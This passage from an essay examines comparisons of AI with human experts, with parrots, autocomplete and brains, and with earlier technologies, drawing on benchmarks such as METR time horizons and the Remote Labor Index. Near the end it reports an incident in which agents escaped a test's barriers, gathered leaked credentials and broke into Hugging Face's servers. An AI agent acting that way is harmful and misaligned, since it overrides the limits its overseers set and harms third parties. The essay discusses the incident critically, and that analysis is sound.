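3. So the model probably has those abilities too.

The first step is often true. The second is one of the best-supported findings in psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and researchers have found the same pattern in mental tests ever since. If r is the correlation between two tests, the best simple prediction is

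expected position on test B = r × position on test A

with both positions in standard deviations from the average. Suppose r is 0.5. Someone in the top 2% on the first test will then, on average, be at about the top 16% on the second. This is why an employer can learn something about an applicant from a degree in an unrelated subject.

But r describes a population of people, which doesn't include language models. The third step works only if whatever connects these abilities in people also connects them in the model. People's abilities go together partly because they depend on the same brain and upbringing. A chemist with a doctorate can also remember yesterday's experiment, notice that a flask is on fire and ask for help when the instructions make no sense. Examiners don't test these abilities because everyone who gets as far as the exam has them. A model is trained differently from a chemist,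 so it may pass the exam without them.

Models do have correlated abilities of their own. A model that beats its rivals at mathematics usually beats them at programming too. The research group Epoch AI relies on this correlation to combine many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The pattern doesn't always hold, however. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software.

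These correlations help to rank models, but they can't convert a model's score into a human level. If models ranked in the same order on chemistry as on reading a clock face, their rankings would correlate perfectly, yet every model might still read clocks worse than a seven-year-old. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI also tried six models on tasks its own staff do. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

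### Why the profile is uneven

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. A jagged system is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and how hard a task is for people does not reliably predict how well the system will do it. Morris warns that users who expect a human-like spread of skills will see the system do well in one area and then use it where it is weak.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues showed this happening in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment with 758 management consultants. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had the model finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better answers. On a further task the researchers chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, about 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60 to 70% of those who had it. Many of the consultants failed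 to notice where the model stopped being useful, even though they were capable people doing familiar work.

Part of the cause is how companies train models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever succeeded. It works well when a program can check the answer, but badly for work such as choosing a research direction.

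Training can also leave gaps inside a single skill. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes a network trained to give answers that depended on certain sums. A probe, a simple program that tries to read a quantity from a network's internal state, recovered the most important sum in 97 to 98% of cases. Yet the network's mistakes clustered near the cutoffs, where a small change in the sum changes the correct answer. The network had learned the sums its task depended on, though unevenly, and had partly lost the others. This is one network on an artificial task, and some of its failures remain unexplained, but the result makes jaggedness look less like random noise.

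Unevenness matters most when a job has several parts. Suppose a job consists of four tasks, all of which must succeed, and success on one doesn't affect the others.

| Chance of success on each task | Average | Chance that all four succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 72.5% on all four | 72.5% | 28% |
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 5% | 72.5% | 4% |
| 95%, 95%, 95%, and a person reliably does the fourth | – | 86% |

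The first row is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, which assumes that the tasks succeed or fail independently. If they all succeeded or failed together, the success rate for the whole job would be 50%, so the rate for single tasks does not determine the rate for whole jobs. The second and third rows have the same average, but the jagged system finishes a seventh as many jobs. The last row shows the same jagged system working with a colleague. A system can therefore be hopeless as a replacement for a worker but excellent as a tool for one, and the term "PhD-level" does not distinguish between these roles.

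### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, developed the most careful human yardstick. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. To find it, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

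chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For an 80% chance, the task has to be shorter:

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

In the 2025 data the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% one.

In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's programming and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

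The 27 hours are how long the tasks would take a person, not how long a model can work without supervision. The model may finish in a fraction of that time. It also fails in half its attempts at tasks of that length. If the old ratio still holds, a user who needs 80% reliability would be limited to tasks that take a person a little over five hours.

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained METR's own code to solve the same problems. METR's task times are closer to a contractor's, so an experienced insider may need much less time than METR lists for a task the model can do.

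News reports simplify the measure further. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. But doubling the length of tasks AI can do does not mean doubling its ability. In a reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length were for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

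The exact number of hours is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined what happens if METR's human times are wrong. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

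Even people who work with the measure find it hard to forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, gave 24 hours as her median guess for the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026) then called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's figure in November was close to her original guess, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so the match may be a coincidence.

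Horizons can be very different for other kinds of work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen, as a person does, were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. Newer models will have improved on these figures, but the spread is still a good reason to name the kind of work when quoting a time horizon.

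The public often hears about the graph without these limits. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share it usually suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That would follow only if most knowledge work resembled METR's tasks, and METR's own experiments with judgement suggest it doesn't. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They were improving at these tasks too, however. In designing tests, they went from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" with the newest models.

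In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November it published a follow-up with figures from its own offices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks related to running models efficiently.

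These results are consistent with the announcement, because the definition includes no success rate. But the word "intern" implies more reliability, since an employer who had seen a human intern finish a three-day project would not expect the same person to fail more than half of the three-hour ones.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's data to argue that METR-style charts are badly misleading. He calculated that, at 80% success, the horizons such charts imply are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its staff's work. His comparison uses an extrapolation from Epoch's index, not METR's own measurements, and some of the tasks that staff give to agents may be impossible for anyone, but the gap is probably too large for those problems to explain completely. Real work comes with vague instructions and unwritten standards, which a benchmark with checkable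 answers has to leave out.

### Freelance projects, research proposals and unknown facts

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) avoids some of these difficulties by using 240 real projects that freelancers had already done for money, such as product animations, architectural plans and small games. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer. People then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

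Thirteen months later, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. By then, anyone who had taken the first result as proof that AI could not do paid work was out of date. Anthropic's table also gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra had led Epoch's index a little earlier, but a reader of that index would not have guessed that a slightly newer rival would score twice as high on freelance work.

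The index still doesn't show that AI can do 41% of a freelancer's job. Its projects start with clear written instructions and end with one delivery, so they leave out finding clients, asking what they meant and making changes. A client who can't tell in advance which projects will succeed also has to check all of them.

Models do much worse at judging research. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with existing expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% by chance. When Wang (2026) reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE…*, newer models scored close to chance or below it.

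With 92 pairs, random guessing would score at least 60% about one time in thirty, so the best model may have had little or no skill. Human experts also disagree about research, and the labels may reflect their shared tastes as well as the quality of the proposals. But 77% is well beyond what luck would produce. People who can prove hard theorems in a field can nearly always tell a promising project in that field from a poor one. Proving theorems and judging safety proposals belong to different fields, though, so asking models to rank mathematics proposals would be a more direct test.

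A third set of results concerns what models do when they don't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models a large number of factual questions and allows them to decline. Its "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions a model gets right:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined or only partly answered)

| Model | Guessing rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
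| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The figures come from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index…* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1…* (2026). The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't get right. If a model with a rate of 59% gets 60 of 100 questions right, it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines or only partly answers the other 16. A user would still find it very different from a model with the same score and a rate of 4%, which would give one or two wrong answers. All four are leading models that someone might call PhD-level. A person who takes that phrase seriously will expect the caution of a good scholar, but will get it from only some of them.

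### When one silly mistake counts for too much

When GPT-5 came out, Altman promised users a PhD-level expert. That same day, users asked it how many times the letter b appears in "blueberry", and it answered three instead of two. Many people concluded that the talk of experts was nonsense.

The mistake refuted the claim that the model was an "expert in anything". But people who concluded that it was generally incompetent were using Altman's reasoning in reverse. An adult who can't find the two b's in "blueberry" probably can't do chemistry either, because people learn the easier skill first. A language model receives text in chunks that often contain several letters, which makes spelling questions awkward for it in a way that chemistry questions are not. The error was evidence about the model's ability to count letters, and it suggested that even tasks that look trivial may need checking.

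Widely shared mistakes are also a biased sample. If a hundred million people each ask a chatbot one question a day, an error that occurs once in a million answers will turn up a hundred times a day, and people will share the funniest. The October proofs have the opposite bias, since the headlines covered the problems that OpenAI's model solved.

Morris says people also underestimate AI when they compare it with perfection. A system that made fewer diagnostic mistakes than doctors could help many people, yet critics sometimes argue that a system should not diagnose patients because it makes mistakes. She also thinks people may reasonably accept slightly worse results if the cost is much lower. It is more useful to compare AI with what would happen without it, which may be no diagnosis for a patient who can't get an appointment.

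An average error rate below a human's is a good start, but this argument also depends on the kinds of error. Two systems can have the same error rate when one misses rashes and the other misses heart attacks. A jagged system may also fail where a doctor never would, so nobody is looking out for those mistakes.

### Copies of a genius

Amodei's "country of geniuses" also compares AI with a population, but copies of one model have largely the same strengths and weaknesses. A country's experts are useful together partly because they differ, so a specialist in one field can correct mistakes that others make in it.

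Suppose 101 experts each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote will be right about 98% of the time. If the 101 are instead copies of one AI model that all give the same answer, the vote will be right 60% of the time, the same as a single copy. Real copies fall in between, since a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts.

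Amodei anticipated part of this objection by suggesting that groups of copies could receive extra training for particular tasks. Unlike people, copies can also try thousands of approaches to a problem at once, and when a program can check the results, only one has to succeed. The country comparison therefore works best for proofs and computer code, and worst for questions such as which research to pursue, where nobody can check the answer quickly and a blind spot shared by the copies would go unnoticed.

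He was also describing a future system, and he stated its abilities in enough detail to test them one by one. The late-2026 results meet some of his conditions and miss others. Models have done better than any mathematician on some famous problems, but their scores on judging research are far below the level of a Nobel Prize winner.

### Human comparisons worth keeping

It would be a mistake to stop comparing AI with people. People understand these comparisons at once, whereas a score of 166 on Epoch's index means nothing to most of them. Cotra considers the time a task takes a person the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. Employers also pay for work by the hour or the project, so someone deciding whether to use AI eventually has to compare it with a person.

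Sound comparisons specify the task, the people and the success rate. "On these science questions, o1 got 78% right and experts with doctorates got 70%" implies nothing about what else the experts could do. The Remote Labor Index is also sound, because it compares one piece of finished work with another. A time horizon is sound if it is given with the kind of task and the 50% success rate, though it is more reliable for showing a trend than for the exact number of hours.

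Comparing a model to a child of a certain age fails because it suggests the full range of a person's abilities at that age, which nobody has measured in the model. An IQ score fails because it is mainly used to predict how someone will do on other tasks, and those predictions rest on data about people. "PhD-level" is acceptable for describing results on a named test, but calling a model "PhD-level" leads readers to expect that it can plan a project, judge other people's ideas and admit ignorance, each of which needs a separate test.

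## Describing what AI is: autocomplete, parrots, brains and aliens

"PhD-level" at least compares AI to people whose abilities anyone can test. Other popular descriptions are about what AI is: a parrot, a blurry copy of the internet, a phone's autocomplete, an artificial brain or an alien mind. People also use these to judge what AI can do, usually by assuming that the way something is built determines its abilities and limits.

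### The parrot and the blurry JPEG

The parrot comparison comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper about the risks of ever-larger language models. The paper describes such a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" refers to the role of chance, since the model picks words according to probabilities.

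"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language pairs forms, such as sounds or letters, with meanings. It concludes that a model has no access to the meanings because its training text contains only the forms. Readers don't notice because they automatically make sense of any text by imagining what its writer knows, wants to say and expects them to know, even when there is no writer. The paper reproduces a passage in which GPT-3, asked about the leader of the Russian mercenary group Wagner, confidently gave a life story that included a seat in parliament he never held.

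Bender and Gebru's team denied that language models understand anything. They also warned about prejudice in the training text, and about researchers who mistake high scores on language tests for progress towards understanding. They did not list tasks that models would never manage. In popular use, though, "parrot" has come to mean that AI can only repeat what people have already written. The paper's definition doesn't imply this, since stitching pieces of text together can produce new sentences. In 2022 Sam Altman of OpenAI joked about the phrase, tweeting "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, interprets the joke as an attempt to defuse a description that undermined his claims about ChatGPT.

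In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) suggested that ChatGPT is a lossy copy of the text on the web. Lossy compression saves space by discarding detail, as the JPEG format does with photographs. His example was a floor plan that a German building company photocopied in 2013. The plan's three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave 14.13 for all three, because the machine had stored a single image for patches that looked alike. A blurry photograph looks blurry, but ChatGPT fills its gaps with grammatical sentences, so its errors are as hard to spot as the wrong room sizes. Chiang also thought that rephrasing makes ChatGPT look clever, because a student who puts an idea in her own words has usually understood it, and people give ChatGPT the same credit.

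The title is easier to remember than the middle of the essay, where Chiang considers a good objection to his own comparison. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator, so very good compression may require something like understanding. Chiang thought language models had not got that far because GPT-3 could nearly always add two-digit numbers but got only 10% of five-digit sums right, apparently by failing to carry the one. That was fair evidence about a model from 2020, but we can't infer much from it about the models of 2026.

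Chiang said his comparison would no longer apply if companies could train new models on the output of old ones, because a JPEG gets worse each time someone saves it again. Companies now do this. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its larger models. Reinforcement learning also trains models on their own output. The quality does not drop, because something outside the model, such as a proof checker, rejects the bad attempts and so adds information in every round, which does not happen when someone resaves a JPEG. Chiang's comparison may still be a good one where nobody can check the output.

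### From mechanism to limit

The autocomplete comparison has no well-known inventor. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that critics dismissed early chatbots as "autocomplete on steroids". The argument behind the phrase goes like this:

1. A language model predicts the next word.
2. The autocomplete on a phone predicts the next word.
3. Autocomplete cannot reason.
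4. So a language model cannot reason.

The first premise is true of the first stage of training. The model assigns a probability to every word that might follow the start of a sentence, and training makes the actual next word more probable. Companies then train the model on people's ratings and on problems with checkable answers, so the finished model no longer simply produces the most likely text. But it still produces its answer one piece at a time, so the premise is close enough to true. The second and third premises are also true.

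The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the premises don't explain *why* autocomplete can't reason. Older text predictors were small and used only the last few words, which better explains why they couldn't reason than the fact that they predicted words. A beginner and a grandmaster both choose one chess move at a time, despite the gap in their skill. Size can matter a great deal, too. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) points out that the idea of stacking layers of artificial neurons goes back to the late 1950s, long before anyone had a network that could hold a conversation.

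The argument needs another premise, that a system trained to predict words can learn only which words tend to follow which. The arithmetic of training gives a reason to doubt this. For each word, the model incurs a penalty:

penalty = −log₂ P(the actual next word)

The penalty is 1 if the model gave the actual word a probability of 1/2, and 10 if it gave the word a probability of 1/1,024. (This is also the number of bits needed to store the word using the model, so predicting text well and compressing it well are the same task.) Suppose the text is "245 + 821 =". A model that can only estimate the answer's size might spread its probability evenly over a thousand numbers, for a penalty of about 10. A model that can add will put nearly all its probability on 1,066, for a penalty close to zero, so training on prediction rewards a model for learning to add.

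A network can also learn about things that never appear in its training data. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that suited the new position. It had learned to keep track of the board because doing so helps to predict the next move.

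None of this guarantees that a model will learn any particular skill. Mitchell describes both sides of the dispute. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network trained to predict text accurately learns a model of the world, including people's hopes and motives. But training rewarded GPT-3 for adding correctly, and it still didn't learn to carry the one. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system that learns only from language would fall far short of the human mind however long it was trained. They may be right about human intelligence as a whole, but that is no reason to expect failure at a specific task such as proving a theorem, where only testing can show what a model can do.

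Language models have written computer-checked proofs of open problems, for which their training text contained no proof to repeat. These proofs refute the strongest version of the autocomplete argument, which is that a language model can't produce correct reasoning that nobody has written before.

Bender suggests another explanation for apparent reasoning, which is that a model outputs likely words and the people testing it interpret them as reasoning. That can happen with an essay, because a generous reader fills in the gaps. It can't explain a successful proof in Lean, because a program checks the proof and rejects it if a single step is wrong. A model also couldn't find such a proof by combining lines at random until a version passed, because a 76,000-line proof with only two plausible choices per line would have 2^76,000 possible versions.

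A critic can still object that the model finds proofs without *really* reasoning, which may be true for some meanings of "reasoning". With those meanings, the objection is no longer about what AI can do.

### Fluent text and false confidence

The parrot paper's warning about fluent text doesn't depend on any argument about how language models work. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot with a few simple rules. If a user typed "You hate me", it answered "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise the program understood nothing. Instead, as Bender recounts, his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

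Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the modern version of this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They note that better models could make the illusion stronger. A current chatbot can keep up a sensible conversation for much longer than ELIZA could.

A person's fluent explanation is decent evidence of knowledge, because it is hard to bluff for long, but a language model can write equally well whether it is right or wrong. Mitchell describes an experiment in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school maths problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190 with or without the small ones, yet all the models in their 2025 tests did substantially worse when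 such details were added. Newer models may do better, but someone who thought of the tested models as parrots would have been more likely to try such a test than someone who thought of them as PhDs.

*Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) correctly points out that a language model performs the same operation when it states a fact as when it invents one, and concludes that its unreliability is structural. But this operation doesn't determine how often a model guesses, because all the leading models generate text in this way, and Artificial Analysis found that some of them guess far more often than others.

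### Brains and aliens

Being made of something like neurons doesn't show that a system can think. The roundworm C. elegans has 302 neurons and cannot add. Yet the idea of an artificial brain often rests on the inference that a neural network must think because it consists of connected units, as brains do. People make the same kind of mistake in the opposite direction when they infer that a system can't think because it was trained to predict words.

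Artificial neural networks only loosely resemble brains. A unit in a network multiplies some numbers, adds them up and passes on the result, which is far less than a living cell does. GPT-3's roughly 175 billion parameters can make it look closer to a human brain than it is, because that is twice the brain's number of neurons. But a parameter is more like the strength of one connection between neurons, and a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections or more. Mitchell emphasises that people, unlike neural networks, have bodies, explore the world and care about what happens to them. These differences are good reasons not to expect a language model to have human motives or make human mistakes, but they don't show which problems it can solve.

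People compared brains to machines long before computers existed. According to Bender, Descartes explained the nervous system by analogy with hydraulic machinery, the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer compared the brain to a piano, and twentieth-century scientists used telephone wiring and then computers as their comparisons. After decades of hearing the brain described as a computer, people may easily conclude that a good enough computer is a brain.

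Comparing AI to brains has been most useful when the comparison was narrow. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) gives the example of learning from rewards, an idea that computer scientists borrowed from animal psychology. The resulting algorithms later helped neuroscientists explain what dopamine neurons do, which is to signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it received. This comparison led to a prediction that researchers could test by measuring particular cells.

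In 2023 the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski wrote that ChatGPT's arrival was "as if a space alien suddenly appeared" and could talk in an eerily human way. The comparison rightly discourages people from assuming that a system good at hard problems must be good at easy ones. But an analogy is supposed to draw on something familiar, and nobody has met an alien. Beyond the idea that aliens are unlike us, people have only films to go on, and aliens in films tend to have plans of their own. Language models are also much less foreign than the comparison suggests, because they learned from human writing, including its prejudices.

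Mitchell makes better use of the idea. Psychologists who study babies and animals can't assume that a correct response came about the way an adult's would, so they design experiments to rule out other explanations. AI researchers need to do the same. One network seemed very good at recognising skin cancer, but it was partly relying on rulers, which appeared more often in pictures of malignant growths.

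### Thinking machines and wishful names

Calling a computer a "thinking machine" presupposes that it thinks. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for using what he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer would name part of a program UNDERSTAND and then assume the program understood something. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, this was one of three mistakes his paper concentrated on. McDermott suggested calling that part G0034 instead, and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it did some understanding.

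LaCroix and colleagues think the habit has spread well beyond programmers. They coined "glosslighting" for the use of a technical term that makes people think of its everyday meaning, while the speaker can always fall back on the technical one. One of their examples is "chain of thought", a method of getting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the 2022 paper that popularised the method, left open whether the network was actually reasoning, despite its title.

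McDermott's test separates the two claims in that title. If we call the method G0034, models still solve more maths problems with it than without it. But nobody would assume that the text G0034 produces accurately records how the model reached its answer. That assumption comes from the word "thought", and it needs separate evidence.

The same test works on belittling names, though LaCroix and colleagues apply the idea only to flattering ones. "Statistical" and "prediction" also have precise technical meanings, but in everyday speech both suggest a rough guess. If critics had to call a language model G0034 instead of autocomplete, they would have to discuss what it has done, including proving theorems.

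LaCroix and colleagues also consider it virtually certain that the public will take such terms in their human sense. They support this with headlines, which show how journalists write rather than what readers believe. Hou and colleagues found in an experiment that human-like wording hardly changed opinions, which is a reason to doubt that the effect is large.

### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

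A more ambitious proposal is to stop comparing AI with any kind of mind. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which help people use what other people know. Their central idea is that such systems reduce something extremely complicated to a summary that people can act on, but lose some information.

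| System | What it summarises | What people get | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | What buyers and sellers know and want | A price | Harm to outsiders, such as carbon emissions |
| Bureaucracy | The lives of millions of people | Categories and statistics | People who don't fit the categories |
| Language model | An enormous body of text | An answer in ordinary language | Cases that are rare in the text, or new |

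This explains several things that comparing AI to a mind does not. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application letter is drawing on letters that thousands of people wrote before. Models tend to do worse on unusual subjects because training rewards them for being right on average. And writers quarrel with AI companies, much as they have always quarrelled with publishers, because each side wants a larger share of the money.

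Farrell and colleagues think large models might transform the world without understanding anything, as markets and bureaucracies did, so they don't mean the comparison to belittle AI.

It is less useful as a guide to what models can do. On this account, models should be least accurate in entirely new situations, such as unsolved mathematical problems, but they have now solved many of these. A library can't contain a proof that nobody has written. The market is a better comparison here because a price can reflect more than any single trader knows, but setting a price is still unlike proving a theorem.

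Agents are even harder to fit into these comparisons. In March 2025 Farrell and colleagues accepted that future AI systems might resemble intelligent agents, but argued that language models resembled them no more than library card catalogues did. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (February 2026), Salvaggio acknowledged that critics of AI now faced a more complex challenge, because companies were selling agents as systems that build things. Later that year OpenAI's agents got past the barriers around a test, collected leaked credentials and used them to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A card catalogue cannot take actions like these, although Sinha objects to the talk of "rogue" agents that followed.

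*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) argues that expecting large models to develop into agents with their own motives is a category error. That may be right about motives, but an agent doesn't need its own motives to break into a server if doing so is a useful step in a task somebody set. Of the comparisons in the proposal, the bureaucracy fits this case best, since bureaucracies act, and sometimes do things that nobody in them wanted. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people decide what the goals are. The term allows for action without implying a human-like mind.

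The proposal by Farrell and colleagues is a better account of where a model's knowledge comes from than of what the model can do with that knowledge.

### "Super intelligence" and plainer names

The name "artificial intelligence" was promotional from the start. John McCarthy chose it in 1955, when he and three colleagues were seeking money for a summer workshop. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two other founders of the field, preferred "complex information processing", which is more modest but would describe payroll software equally well.

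On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "superintelligence" and "SI", but leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The order covers websites, reports and policy documents (Free Press Journal, *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). In December some agencies were still using "AI". Trump defended the new name as "a much more accurate term", saying "It's not artificial, it's super" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

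"Super intelligence" isn't a more accurate name. "Superintelligence" normally means an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. The best public models don't meet that standard, since they still fail at more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and a program that sorts an agency's post doesn't come close. The order renamed agencies' programs without changing what they can do, so the new name is a wishful mnemonic applied nationwide.

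Bender objects that even "AI" groups together systems with little in common, such as chatbots, chess programs and face-matching software. An impressive chatbot can make people trust a face-matching system that works badly. The new name makes this worse because it also implies that every system in the group has the same high level of ability.

Calling existing software "superintelligence" also makes the word less useful. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon. He meant something that doesn't exist yet, but in federal documents the word now covers software that agencies have been using for years. Someone who reads both could reasonably be confused about what he was warning of.

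No one knows whether the name changes anyone's opinion of AI. "Super" implies great ability, so it could affect opinions more than the human-like verbs that Hou and colleagues tested. Any effect could also wear off. Most people now say "AI" without considering whether it is intelligent, and in a few years they may say "SI" the same way.

Plainer descriptions avoid these problems, but they can leave out something important.

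| Common wording | Plainer wording | What the plainer wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Super intelligence, for a mail sorter | A program that sorts letters by subject | Very little |
| Reasoning model | A model that writes out steps before its answer | That the steps often improve the answer |
| Hallucination | A false statement in fluent text | That the model may have invented it, not copied someone's mistake |
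| Rogue agent | A program that used leaked credentials to enter another company's servers | Whether anyone intended it |
| Autocomplete | A program trained to predict text | What it learned in order to do so |

The plain wording for the Hugging Face incident is more informative than "rogue", and arguably more alarming. The plain wording in the last row, "a program trained to predict text", is accurate but doesn't help much, because it would not have led anyone to expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Naming a system by its task can also mislead, because a single language model may translate letters, write software and prove theorems. Freire and colleagues recommend describing AI systems by the specific capacities they have demonstrated, but this takes a sentence instead of a word, and few headlines have room for it.

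## Comparing AI with earlier technologies: electricity, the steam engine and the atomic bomb

People who compare AI to electricity or the atomic bomb are predicting how much it will change the world and how soon, whereas those who call it a parrot or a brain are describing what it is. In 2024 Jamie Dimon, who heads the bank JPMorgan Chase, told shareholders to think of the printing press, the steam engine, electricity, computing and the internet, as Parmy Olson (2024) noted in the Taipei Times. But some of these technologies took much longer than others to have an effect, so each suggests a different future for AI.

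| Earlier technology | What people usually conclude about AI | How long the earlier technology took |
|---|---|---|
| Printing press | The alarm will pass | Decades to spread across Europe from the 1450s |
| Steam engine | It will change most work, slowly | First successful engine in 1712, gains in British productivity after 1830 |
| Electricity | It will reach everything once people reorganise around it | Edison's New York power station in 1882, large factory gains in the 1920s |
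| Internet | It will spread within years and do both good and harm | The 1990s and 2000s |
| Atomic bomb | It will give sudden, decisive power to whoever gets it first | Discovery of fission in 1938, Hiroshima in 1945 |

Someone who compares AI to the steam engine might expect its main effects to take more than a century to arrive, while someone who compares it to the atomic bomb might expect them in under seven years.

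The length of the wait also depends on the starting date. Olson argues that steam took centuries to spread and AI only a few decades, but AI's early history was about as slow as steam's if we count from the perceptron, an early neural network from 1958. ChatGPT appeared 64 years later, which is also the gap between Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 and the first of James Watt's much better engines to go into service, in 1776.

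### Why factories were slow to gain from electricity

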